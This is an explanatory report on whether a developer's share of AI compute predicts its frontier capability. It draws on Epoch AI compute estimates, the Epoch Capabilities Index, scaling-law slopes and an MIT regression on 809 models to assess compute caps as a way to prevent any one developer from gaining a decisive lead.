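# Does a developer's share of AI compute predict its share of frontier AI capability?

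## What the question asks and how compute and capability are measured

Companies build AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by running enormous amounts of calculation on specialised chips. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation and the capacity of the chips that perform it. The "frontier" consists of the most capable systems at any given time, which a small number of developers produce. Compute is easier to observe than other inputs to frontier AI, such as research ideas, because chips are bought and sold and use electricity that is billed. A government that wanted to stop one company or state from dominating AI might therefore start by capping the share of compute that any single actor may hold.

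A rule that limited every developer to a quarter of AI compute might not limit each one to about a quarter of frontier capability, meaning what the best models can do. It would not if better methods or copying other developers' models let a developer with a modest share of compute get ahead of its rivals. The rule would also achieve little if extra compute added little capability. Compute and capability are measured in different kinds of units, which affects what the question can mean.

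### What developers do with compute

An AI chip does many multiplications and additions at once. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model produces good output, and running the model uses them to calculate a response to a request.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces one model. Experiment compute goes into the research before that run, including trials at various sizes, tests of new ideas, and models that are never released. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and the developer's own staff.

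Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on compute for research and development with estimates of what it cost to train the models they released. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of $5 billion), and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The spending figures for the two Chinese firms come from their stock-market filings, while OpenAI's is an estimate. MiniMax's percentage depends on a rough guess about one video model, and it falls to 12.2% without that model family. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the operations performed than of the dollars spent.

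Inference uses much of the remaining compute. OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending into research and development, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Inference serves customers, but it can also improve a model's performance. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more compute on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer, and reports particularly large gains from it on hard problems in mathematics, software and science. A developer can also switch chips from inference to experiments, provided that it controls them.

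### Using chips and owning them

AI developers often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. When a lab is part of a large company, the parent may own far more compute than the lab can use. Google, for example, rents many of its chips to outside customers and needs others for its own products. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used around half of Google's AI compute in 2025, but it calls this guess very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be a third or two-thirds.

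A limit on compute ownership would therefore constrain the cloud companies but barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic. Rental contracts can also move compute between rivals without a sale. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that had been used by SpaceX's AI lab, a competitor of Anthropic. This moved a large block of compute from one frontier developer to another without changing who owned it. The compute a developer uses is a better predictor of what it can build than the compute it owns.

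Counting compute by who uses it also leaves some unclear cases. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and OpenAI may not be able to redirect those servers to research. Whether to include them in OpenAI's total is a judgement call. Epoch AI estimates that such choices change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%.

### H100-equivalents

Developers use chips of many designs, so chip counts alone are a poor measure of compute. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplying by the number of chips. Numbers in 8-bit format are compact and low-precision, and are common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as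 an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A developer's compute share is its part of the H100-equivalents used by a stated group, and the choice of group can change that share a great deal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million. A developer using 2 million would have a tenth of that total, but a third of the compute used by five leading labs if it and the other four used 6 million between them. A legal limit of 25% would restrict this developer only if its share were measured among the five labs.

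The unit is based on the manufacturer's stated peak speed. It leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and how fast chips can pass data to each other, even though a chip that is waiting for data calculates nothing. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu assumed that developers get a smaller fraction of its peak speed in practice. The unit undervalues the H200, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100, because peak speed doesn't reflect the extra memory.

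H100-equivalents leave out memory and communication between chips, which can matter a lot for inference. Epoch AI has built a separate index of inference performance that includes both. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year by that index, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Two developers with equal H100-equivalents may therefore differ considerably in how many users or agents they can serve.

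The figures for individual developers are also estimates. Companies rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the figures from electricity use, cloud bills and chip purchases, without adjusting for idle machines. Its 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. With ranges this wide, a difference of a few percentage points between two developers' shares does not show which has more compute.

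### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what models can do. A single benchmark covers only a narrow span of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Developers also report results on different sets of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date.

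The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different papers. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The score to expect from a given model on a given benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the scores on record. Two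 models with no benchmark in common are still placed on the same scale, because other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. A model needs at least four usable scores to be included. Epoch AI fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that, at the index's launch, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

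Epoch AI calculates ECI from benchmark scores alone and makes no assumptions about compute, release date or developer, so if ECI rises with compute, that relationship is not built into the index. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from settings that allow different amounts of reasoning before an answer, Epoch AI uses the highest. A model's ECI therefore partly reflects the inference compute used to get its best results.

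The main weakness of the index is that it reduces capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and they chose it for simplicity. When they compared predicted with actual scores, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a clearer example. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the post proposes four skill axes instead of one.

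This matters more for judging a developer's power than for ranking developers overall. Someone who fears domination by one developer cares about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or speeding up AI research, and a developer could lead in one of these while ranking second or third on the general index. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber operations, and the cyber score uses benchmarks that the general index does not include.

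Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail. Developers may publish only their favorable results, a bias that Epoch AI reduces by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. The index omits private models with no published scores. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and employs two of its five authors, although the code is public.

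### Why capability has no shares

Developers' compute can be added together and divided into shares. If five developers use a total of 6 million H100-equivalents, their shares sum to 100%, and one developer's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Capability doesn't divide this way, because a second developer can release a model as good as the leader's without making the leader's model any worse.

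Ability scores also can't be meaningfully converted into shares. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns against calling a model with "ability 1.8" twice as able as one with "ability 0.9". On the ECI scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, which would give GPT-5 59% of the pair's combined capability. On the present ECI scale, they score 150 and 130, which would give GPT-5 54%. The two scales have different zeros and units, and both choices are arbitrary. The ratio between two gaps stays the same when the zero and unit change, but percentages of a total change with the zero, so a "share of frontier capability" needs a substitute, of which there are at least three.

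One measure of capability is which developer has the top score. In an Epoch AI table with data to December 2025, Google DeepMind led with Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0. But the two models' 90% ranges overlap heavily, so their order may be due to noise.

Another measure is how far other developers trail the leader, in points or in months. Anthropic's best model in the same table trailed the leader by 4 points. The capability lag, in months, is the time between the leader reaching a score and a follower reaching it. OpenAI's o3 model reached 146.8 in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 passed that score twelve weeks later. Months are easier to interpret than points, but nobody can observe a lag until the follower has caught up. To estimate a current lag, one divides the gap in points by the recent rate of progress. Ho and colleagues did this in late 2025, when the top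 ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. They judged that the leading labs were probably a few months apart.

The remaining substitute is each developer's share of new record scores. Six models in Epoch AI's table raised the highest score during 2025, four from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Shares of records do sum to 100%, but they give equal weight to GPT-5 Pro, which raised the record by 0.3 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, which raised it by 3.7. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had the highest score, OpenAI had set most of the year's records, and Anthropic had set none but was only a few points behind the top score. A claim that compute share predicts capability could therefore be true on one measure and false on another.

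### Caps and leads

Chips are only part of what determines a model's strength. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less compute to reach a given level of capability, and a limit on a developer's chips does not limit the efficiency of its methods. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with half its rival's chips has one and a half times the rival's effective compute if its methods need only a third of the operations to reach the same capability.

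Limits on compute take several forms. A cap on training runs limits the number of operations anyone may use to produce one model. A cap on hardware limits the number or type of chips an actor may have, regardless of how it uses them. A cap on share limits an actor to a set fraction of the capacity that a stated group uses, so its allowance grows when others in the group add chips. Any of these caps constrains an actor only if it is lower than what the actor would otherwise use, so a 40% cap on share has no effect on a developer whose share would be 25% anyway.

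Such caps aim to prevent a decisive lead, meaning one so large or lasting that rivals cannot catch up before the leader uses it to gain power over them. This definition sets no threshold in points or months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January of that year. A four-month lead is short if the leader can only sell a better chatbot, but it could be decisive if the leader's models can disable a rival's computer systems or do the research that would widen the gap.

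## How much capability extra compute buys

Each doubling of a developer's compute improves its models by roughly the same amount, so each gain takes twice as much additional compute as the last. Researchers call the regular relationship between compute and performance a scaling law. They can use it to estimate how many points on a capability index, or how many months of progress, a given compute gap corresponds to.

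### Scaling laws

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its error measures how far those predictions are from the actual text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that this error falls as a power of the compute used:

error = K × compute^(−b)

K and b are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If b were 0.1, that factor would be 0.79, so an error of 100 would fall to 79, then 63, then 50, and halving it would take a thousand times as much compute.

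Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's error as the sum of a part that shrinks as the model grows, a part that shrinks as the text grows, and a constant. A developer that only enlarged its models would soon gain little, because the error due to limited text would remain.

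Task scores can't exceed 100%, so they can't keep rising in a straight line as compute grows. Researchers get around this by converting a score into log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. When a model makes few mistakes, its log-odds are close to −ln(error rate), so if its error rate falls as a power law in compute, its log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

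This straight line is an observed pattern. Nothing guarantees it in advance, because errors in predicting text are not the same as errors on a benchmark. Ruan and colleagues reported the pattern in 2024, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) builds its analysis on it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same structure. Its formula for the expected score on a benchmark can be rearranged as

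C = D + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. If log-odds on benchmarks rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then ECI should too. Ho and colleagues found that it roughly does.

### What a compute ratio is worth

The general form of the relationship uses effective compute:

capability = constant + s × ln(efficiency × compute)

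The slope s is the number of points a developer gains each time its effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Only ratios of compute matter in this formula, so a developer with twice its rival's compute and equally efficient methods leads by s × ln 2 points, whether they have 2 million and 1 million chips or 20 million and 10 million.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate s at about 6.5 ECI points by fitting a straight line to ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute for many models in Epoch AI's data. They needed the estimate to judge whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep speeding up their own progress. They report it as an "elasticity", the percentage change in capability when training compute rises by one percent. Because they define capability as e raised to the power of ECI, the elasticity equals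 the slope in ECI points.

The conversion to months depends on how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and in an earlier analysis estimated about 15 points a year since April 2024. The last column of the table lists pairs of record-setting OpenAI models whose scores differ by a similar amount.

| Compute ratio | Gap in points (6.5 × ln of the ratio) | Gap in months | Comparable step |
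|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | about 4 | o1 (December 2024) to o3 (April 2025) |
| 3 | 7.1 | about 6 | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| 10 | 15.0 | 12 to 13 | o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) |

A large difference in compute share therefore becomes a fairly modest difference in score. Suppose one developer uses 40% of the compute in a group of five and the other four use 15% each. The leader has 2.7 times as much as each rival, which gives it a lead of 6.4 points, or a little over five months. If a cap cuts the leader's share to 25% and the others split the rest equally, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the lead to 1.9 points, or about a month and a half. Cutting the leader's share by more than a third shortens its lead by less than four months.

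This example assumes that all five developers have equally efficient methods and use the same fraction of their chips to train their best model. The formula includes only the compute that went into one model, but developers also use their chips for experiments and customer service. A developer with spare chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which would raise its efficiency and widen the gap.

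### How reliable the slope is

To arrive at 6.5, Cunningham and colleagues assume, among other things, that compute and algorithmic efficiency affect capability only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. This requires that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. They acknowledge evidence that recent methods have saved more in large runs. If so, 6.5 would still describe the effect of extra compute, but not necessarily the effect of better methods.

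They also assume that the line stays straight. They say it has looked close to straight over many orders of magnitude of compute, but they would like data from after 2024 to check whether it has started to bend.

A line fitted across many models can also overstate the effect of compute if it ignores methods, because newer models generally have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing models only within the same family, meaning models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods and data. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168.

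These slopes are on the paper's original scale. Judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on each scale, one original unit equals about 24 current ECI points, so the average slope becomes about 4 points rather than 6.5. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and models that shift older scores.

Epoch AI's current scores allow a more direct check. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same data, so the larger one took about ten times as much compute. Epoch AI scores them at 98.4 and 113.6, and the 15.2-point gap is almost exactly what a slope of 6.5 predicts. The gains were smaller for Llama 3.1. Its largest version has about 50 times as many parameters as its smallest but scores only 13.6 points higher, which implies a slope of about 3.5. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added 3.5 points,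 when a slope of 6.5 predicts 11.

The results from either family could be misleading. The 90% range for the smallest Llama 2 model spans 16 points, and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result because they could not explain why the slope was so low. But the small gain among the largest Llama 3.1 models might mean that extra compute improves larger models less.

The whole field's rate of progress gives another check on the slope. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Together these would multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. If that growth produced the observed 14 to 15 points a year, the slope would be between 5 and 6. It would be lower if efficiency has been improving faster than they assume.

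The evidence therefore supports a slope between about 3.5 and 6.5, with the published figure at the top of the range. At a slope of 4, doubling compute adds 2.8 points, or two to three months, and a tenfold increase adds 9.2 points, or seven to eight months.

The same compute ratio also gives a shorter lead in months when the field is progressing faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, so a lead of 4.5 points would have lasted nearly seven months then, instead of four.

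### What a few points can mean

Epoch AI describes ECI as a linear scale, on which a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere, but warns that other quantities people care about need not be linear in ECI. One such quantity is the length of task a model can complete, which researchers measure as a time horizon. This is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a set success rate.

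When Epoch AI launched the ECI, time horizons roughly doubled with every 5-point increase in the index. At that rate, and with a slope of 6.5, twice the compute would make the time horizon almost twice as long, and ten times the compute would make it eight times as long.

Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon grows with e^(3.69 × C), where C is the score on their own scale. Their fit accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. With their lower slope of 0.168, twice the compute gives a time horizon about 1.5 times as long, and ten times the compute gives one about four times as long. A developer with half its rival's compute would have models that manage tasks between half and two-thirds as long, a much larger gap than "4.5 points out of 160" suggests.

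A small gap can also matter a great deal near a threshold, the level at which a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Under the ECI formula, the difference in two models' expected scores depends on the benchmark's slope. If two models are 4.5 points apart, one 2.25 points below a benchmark's difficulty and the other 2.25 points above it, their expected scores are 45% and 55% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, they are 38% and 62%. If a benchmark tested one narrow skill and had a slope of 1, the scores would be 10% and 90%.

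Tasks with many steps increase the difference further. A break-in to a computer system might need 20 steps in a row to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all 20 in about 12% of attempts. If the steps have the same slope as ARC-AGI, a model 4.5 points better gets each one right about 96% of the time and completes all 20 in 43% of attempts. Twice the compute would then more than triple the success rate.

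A developer that crosses the threshold for a particular ability is the only one with that ability until its rivals catch up. If it has twice the compute of its nearest rival, that might take about four months. A general capability index cannot show where on its scale a particular ability will appear.

### The evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" of private techniques that makes their models better than rivals' models with the same compute. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and they added closed models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

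Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses. They used a regression, a method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The formula was

log-odds of score = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The logarithm is to base 10, so β is the gain from ten times as much compute. The period effect captures progress that all developers share and can differ between three periods of roughly equal length. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", which includes good training data and fine-tuning methods as well as inventions. The model effect is the remainder, such as a model's specialisation or a training run that went unusually well.

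The estimate for β was 0.79. A model that scores 50% would reach about 56% with twice the compute and about 69% with ten times as much.

Dividing any of the other effects by β and raising 10 to the result gives the multiple of compute that would have improved the score by the same amount. The latest period effect was 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a model from the start of 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024.

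Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much performance out of each unit of compute as a baseline group of small developers, while Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After they removed the period and developer effects, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile.

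Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Shared progress and developer effects together explain about a fifth, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

The results differ when only the best model in each period is considered. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the first period, at 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last, at 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 operations, a factor of about 5,000. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

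These two percentages are less informative than they look. The contribution of compute is a multiple of its logarithm, so its size depends on the starting level chosen. If we counted from a single operation, compute would account for more than 90% of each model's performance in the same regression. The change between the two models does not depend on the starting level, and it supports the same conclusion. Log-odds rose by 2.5, and the increase in compute alone would have raised them by 2.9.

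Compute mattered less for small models that match earlier performance. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. The compute it needed fell by a factor of 50 over the period, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. Including small developers raises the factor to about 8,000. A developer with little compute can therefore reach last year's capability, even if it cannot reach this year's.

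Mertens and colleagues conclude that no single company or country is likely to sustain dominance in AI without superior access to compute. Their evidence supports this as a claim about keeping up with a frontier whose compute grows by a factor of thousands, but it does not show that the developer with the most compute at a given time will have the best model.

### How far the result holds

The study by Mertens and colleagues leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because its data do not cover the compute these models use to work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers put them back, compute remained the largest factor in progress at the frontier but accounted for less of it. Every model that has set a new ECI record since September 2024 is a reasoning model, so the study describes how developers made progress before reasoning models began setting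 the records.

**Estimated compute.** OpenAI and other closed developers do not publish the size of their models or training data. For 16 models, the researchers relied on estimates from one website, LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. One of these models is GPT-4.5, the end point of the comparison over time. If its true compute were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute to the rise in log-odds would be 2.1 rather than 2.9. GPT-4.5 also scored well below what the regression predicts for its compute, which could be because the model was inefficient or because the estimate was too high.

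When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these 16 models, the top model in the last period was DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published its details.

| Change in log-odds of the top score | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Due to compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Due to shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Due to the developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Due to the individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
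| Actual rise, from the two scores | +2.5 | +1.8 |

Compute is still the largest contributor, but it no longer accounts for the whole rise. The four parts in the right-hand column add up to 1.2, but the scores imply a rise of 1.8, so the published breakdown must contain an error and is only approximate.

MMLU-Pro covers many subjects but is a single multiple-choice test, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Compute still accounted for 75% of the top model's performance in the first period and 73% in the last. But efficiency varied 186-fold between individual models, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Some developers may have concentrated on mathematics, which suggests that compute predicts performance less well on any one skill than on a broad test.

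The data are too weak to show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has a "secret sauce" that the other two lack. OpenAI is estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as small developers, but one standard error in either direction gives a range of 1.4 to 79 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise.

The 61-fold figure is also a poor guide to differences between leading developers. It comes from comparing Microsoft and Nvidia with small developers, and many of the most efficient models in the data are small. Developer effects, as defined, include help from "teacher" models, whose compute is not counted in the smaller model's total. In a separate regression on 61 large models from major developers, the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI differ by no more than a factor of about three.

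The slope was flatter among the same 61 large models, where ten times the compute raised log-odds by only 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. At the lower slope, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds. Compute would still be the largest single factor, though not the only important one. This fits the weak gains at the top of the Llama 3.1 family and suggests that extra compute may raise capability less at the frontier than an average over all models implies. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the slope over time.

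### Why compute explains growth better than rankings

Compute can explain nearly all of the progress at the frontier but only a third of the differences between models, because a factor can explain differences only to the extent that it varies among the things being compared. Age, for example, accounts for almost all of a child's growth between five and fifteen, but it explains little of the difference in height within a class of ten-year-olds, who are all about the same age.

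The top models of 2023 and 2025 differed 5,000-fold in compute, enough to outweigh all other causes. Developers competing at the same time may differ by a factor of two or three, and with a gap that small, other causes matter as much as compute. The make-up of the sample also lowers the percentage of the variation in scores that compute explains. Many of the 809 models were adapted from existing models, and the researchers assigned them the compute of the original. On the leaderboard, 770 models descended from 211 originals. Models with the same recorded compute can therefore have different scores, and compute can't explain any of that difference.

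The size of these other causes gives a rough idea of how often more compute would produce a better model. Suppose two developers are equally efficient on average, and the efficiency of individual models varies independently along a bell curve with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues measured. A model with twice its rival's compute would then score higher about 63% of the time, rising to about 70% with three times the compute and about 87% with ten times.

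These odds probably understate the advantage of compute among leading developers. The 41-fold spread includes small and specialised models, while a developer takes more care with its flagship and can discard failed attempts. If the spread were only about sixfold, a developer with twice its rival's compute would have the better model 75% of the time, and one with ten times the compute about 99% of the time. On either assumption, a tenfold advantage strongly predicts who has the better model, but a twofold advantage leaves the rival a substantial chance of being ahead.

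## Compute and model rankings at the leading American developers

Five American developers probably used more AI compute than any others at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it). OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and the other three fell in between. An advantage of that size makes a better model likely but far from certain.

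Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate and a 90% range for each developer. The last column of the table shows each central estimate as a share of the five developers' total, 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 28% |
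| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 10% |

On these figures, a cap of 40% of the five developers' compute would have affected none of them. Under a 25% cap, with the other three taking over the surplus chips, OpenAI would have lost about 12% of its compute and Google DeepMind about 3%. At a slope of 6.5, the top of the plausible range, OpenAI's loss would have lowered its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 0.8 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

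### Where the estimates come from

The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. It divides the power among those chip types, calculates how many of each that could run, and converts the result into H100-equivalents. As a check, a second estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

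The main source for Anthropic's compute is its competitor OpenAI, which estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI lowers Anthropic's figure slightly because about half of that power probably runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do about a quarter less calculation per watt than Anthropic's other chips. Anthropic's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap, but Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. If 42% were the true ratio of compute, OpenAI's expected lead over Anthropic would be 5.6 points, compared with 2.5 under the central estimates.

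Google and Meta don't disclose how much compute their AI labs receive, so Epoch AI estimates it. For Google, it starts with the company's whole fleet of about 5 million H100-equivalents, subtracts the chips that were probably not yet installed, and assigns 46% of the remaining 3.4 million to DeepMind. Meta probably had 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, and Epoch AI assigns about half of them to Meta's AI lab and the rest to the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. It calls the evidence for this split rough.

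SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it keeps most of its chips in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has published figures for both.

These uncertainties matter most at the top of the table. If the central estimate for OpenAI is right, DeepMind's expected position ranges from 3.6 points behind OpenAI to 2.5 points ahead. Nobody outside the two companies can be confident which had more compute.

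### Which developers have set records

Epoch AI lists ECI scores by model and release date, with data to August 2026. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, 18 models had the highest score of any model when they came out. OpenAI released 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Meta and xAI released none. OpenAI models had the top score on about 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 2026.

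OpenAI has set far more of the records than its 28% share of compute would suggest, but counting records exaggerates small differences. All the leading developers are improving, so whichever one publishes next has a good chance of setting a record, and a developer that publishes more often gets more chances. OpenAI set three records in the eleven weeks from 5 February to 23 April 2026.

The list of record-setting models leaves out near misses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026 that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, below the standing record of 155.07, so it did not make the list. Epoch AI notes that some changes of leader rest on differences smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Among models that took the lead after GPT-4, the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

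Epoch AI's recalculations of the index can also change who holds a record. In an edition from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. In the later edition, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. Meta's Muse Spark dropped two points between the same editions. GPT-5.2 Pro also scores above Gemini 3 Pro in the later edition, which puts OpenAI in the lead at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind held that lead in an earlier table.

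### Expected and actual gaps

A better test compares the size of the gaps. The next table shows each developer's gap from OpenAI. The expected gap is 6.5 times the logarithm of the ratio of OpenAI's compute to the other developer's in December 2025. The actual gap is the difference between the scores of the two developers' best released models on the later edition of the index.

| Developer | Expected gap behind OpenAI (points) | Actual gap, end of 2025 | Actual gap, start of August 2026 |
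|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic | 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.8 ahead |
| Meta | 3.6 | 22.0 | 7.4 |
| SpaceXAI | 6.8 | 8.2 | 7.8 |

Compute rank predicted capability rank well at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ranked first, second and third on both, while Meta and SpaceXAI held fourth and fifth place in opposite orders. Two random rankings of five developers would match at least this closely about 4% of the time.

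By August 2026, Anthropic had moved from third to first, DeepMind had dropped to third, and the bottom three were within a point of each other. The developers have since released newer models, such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the order may have changed again.

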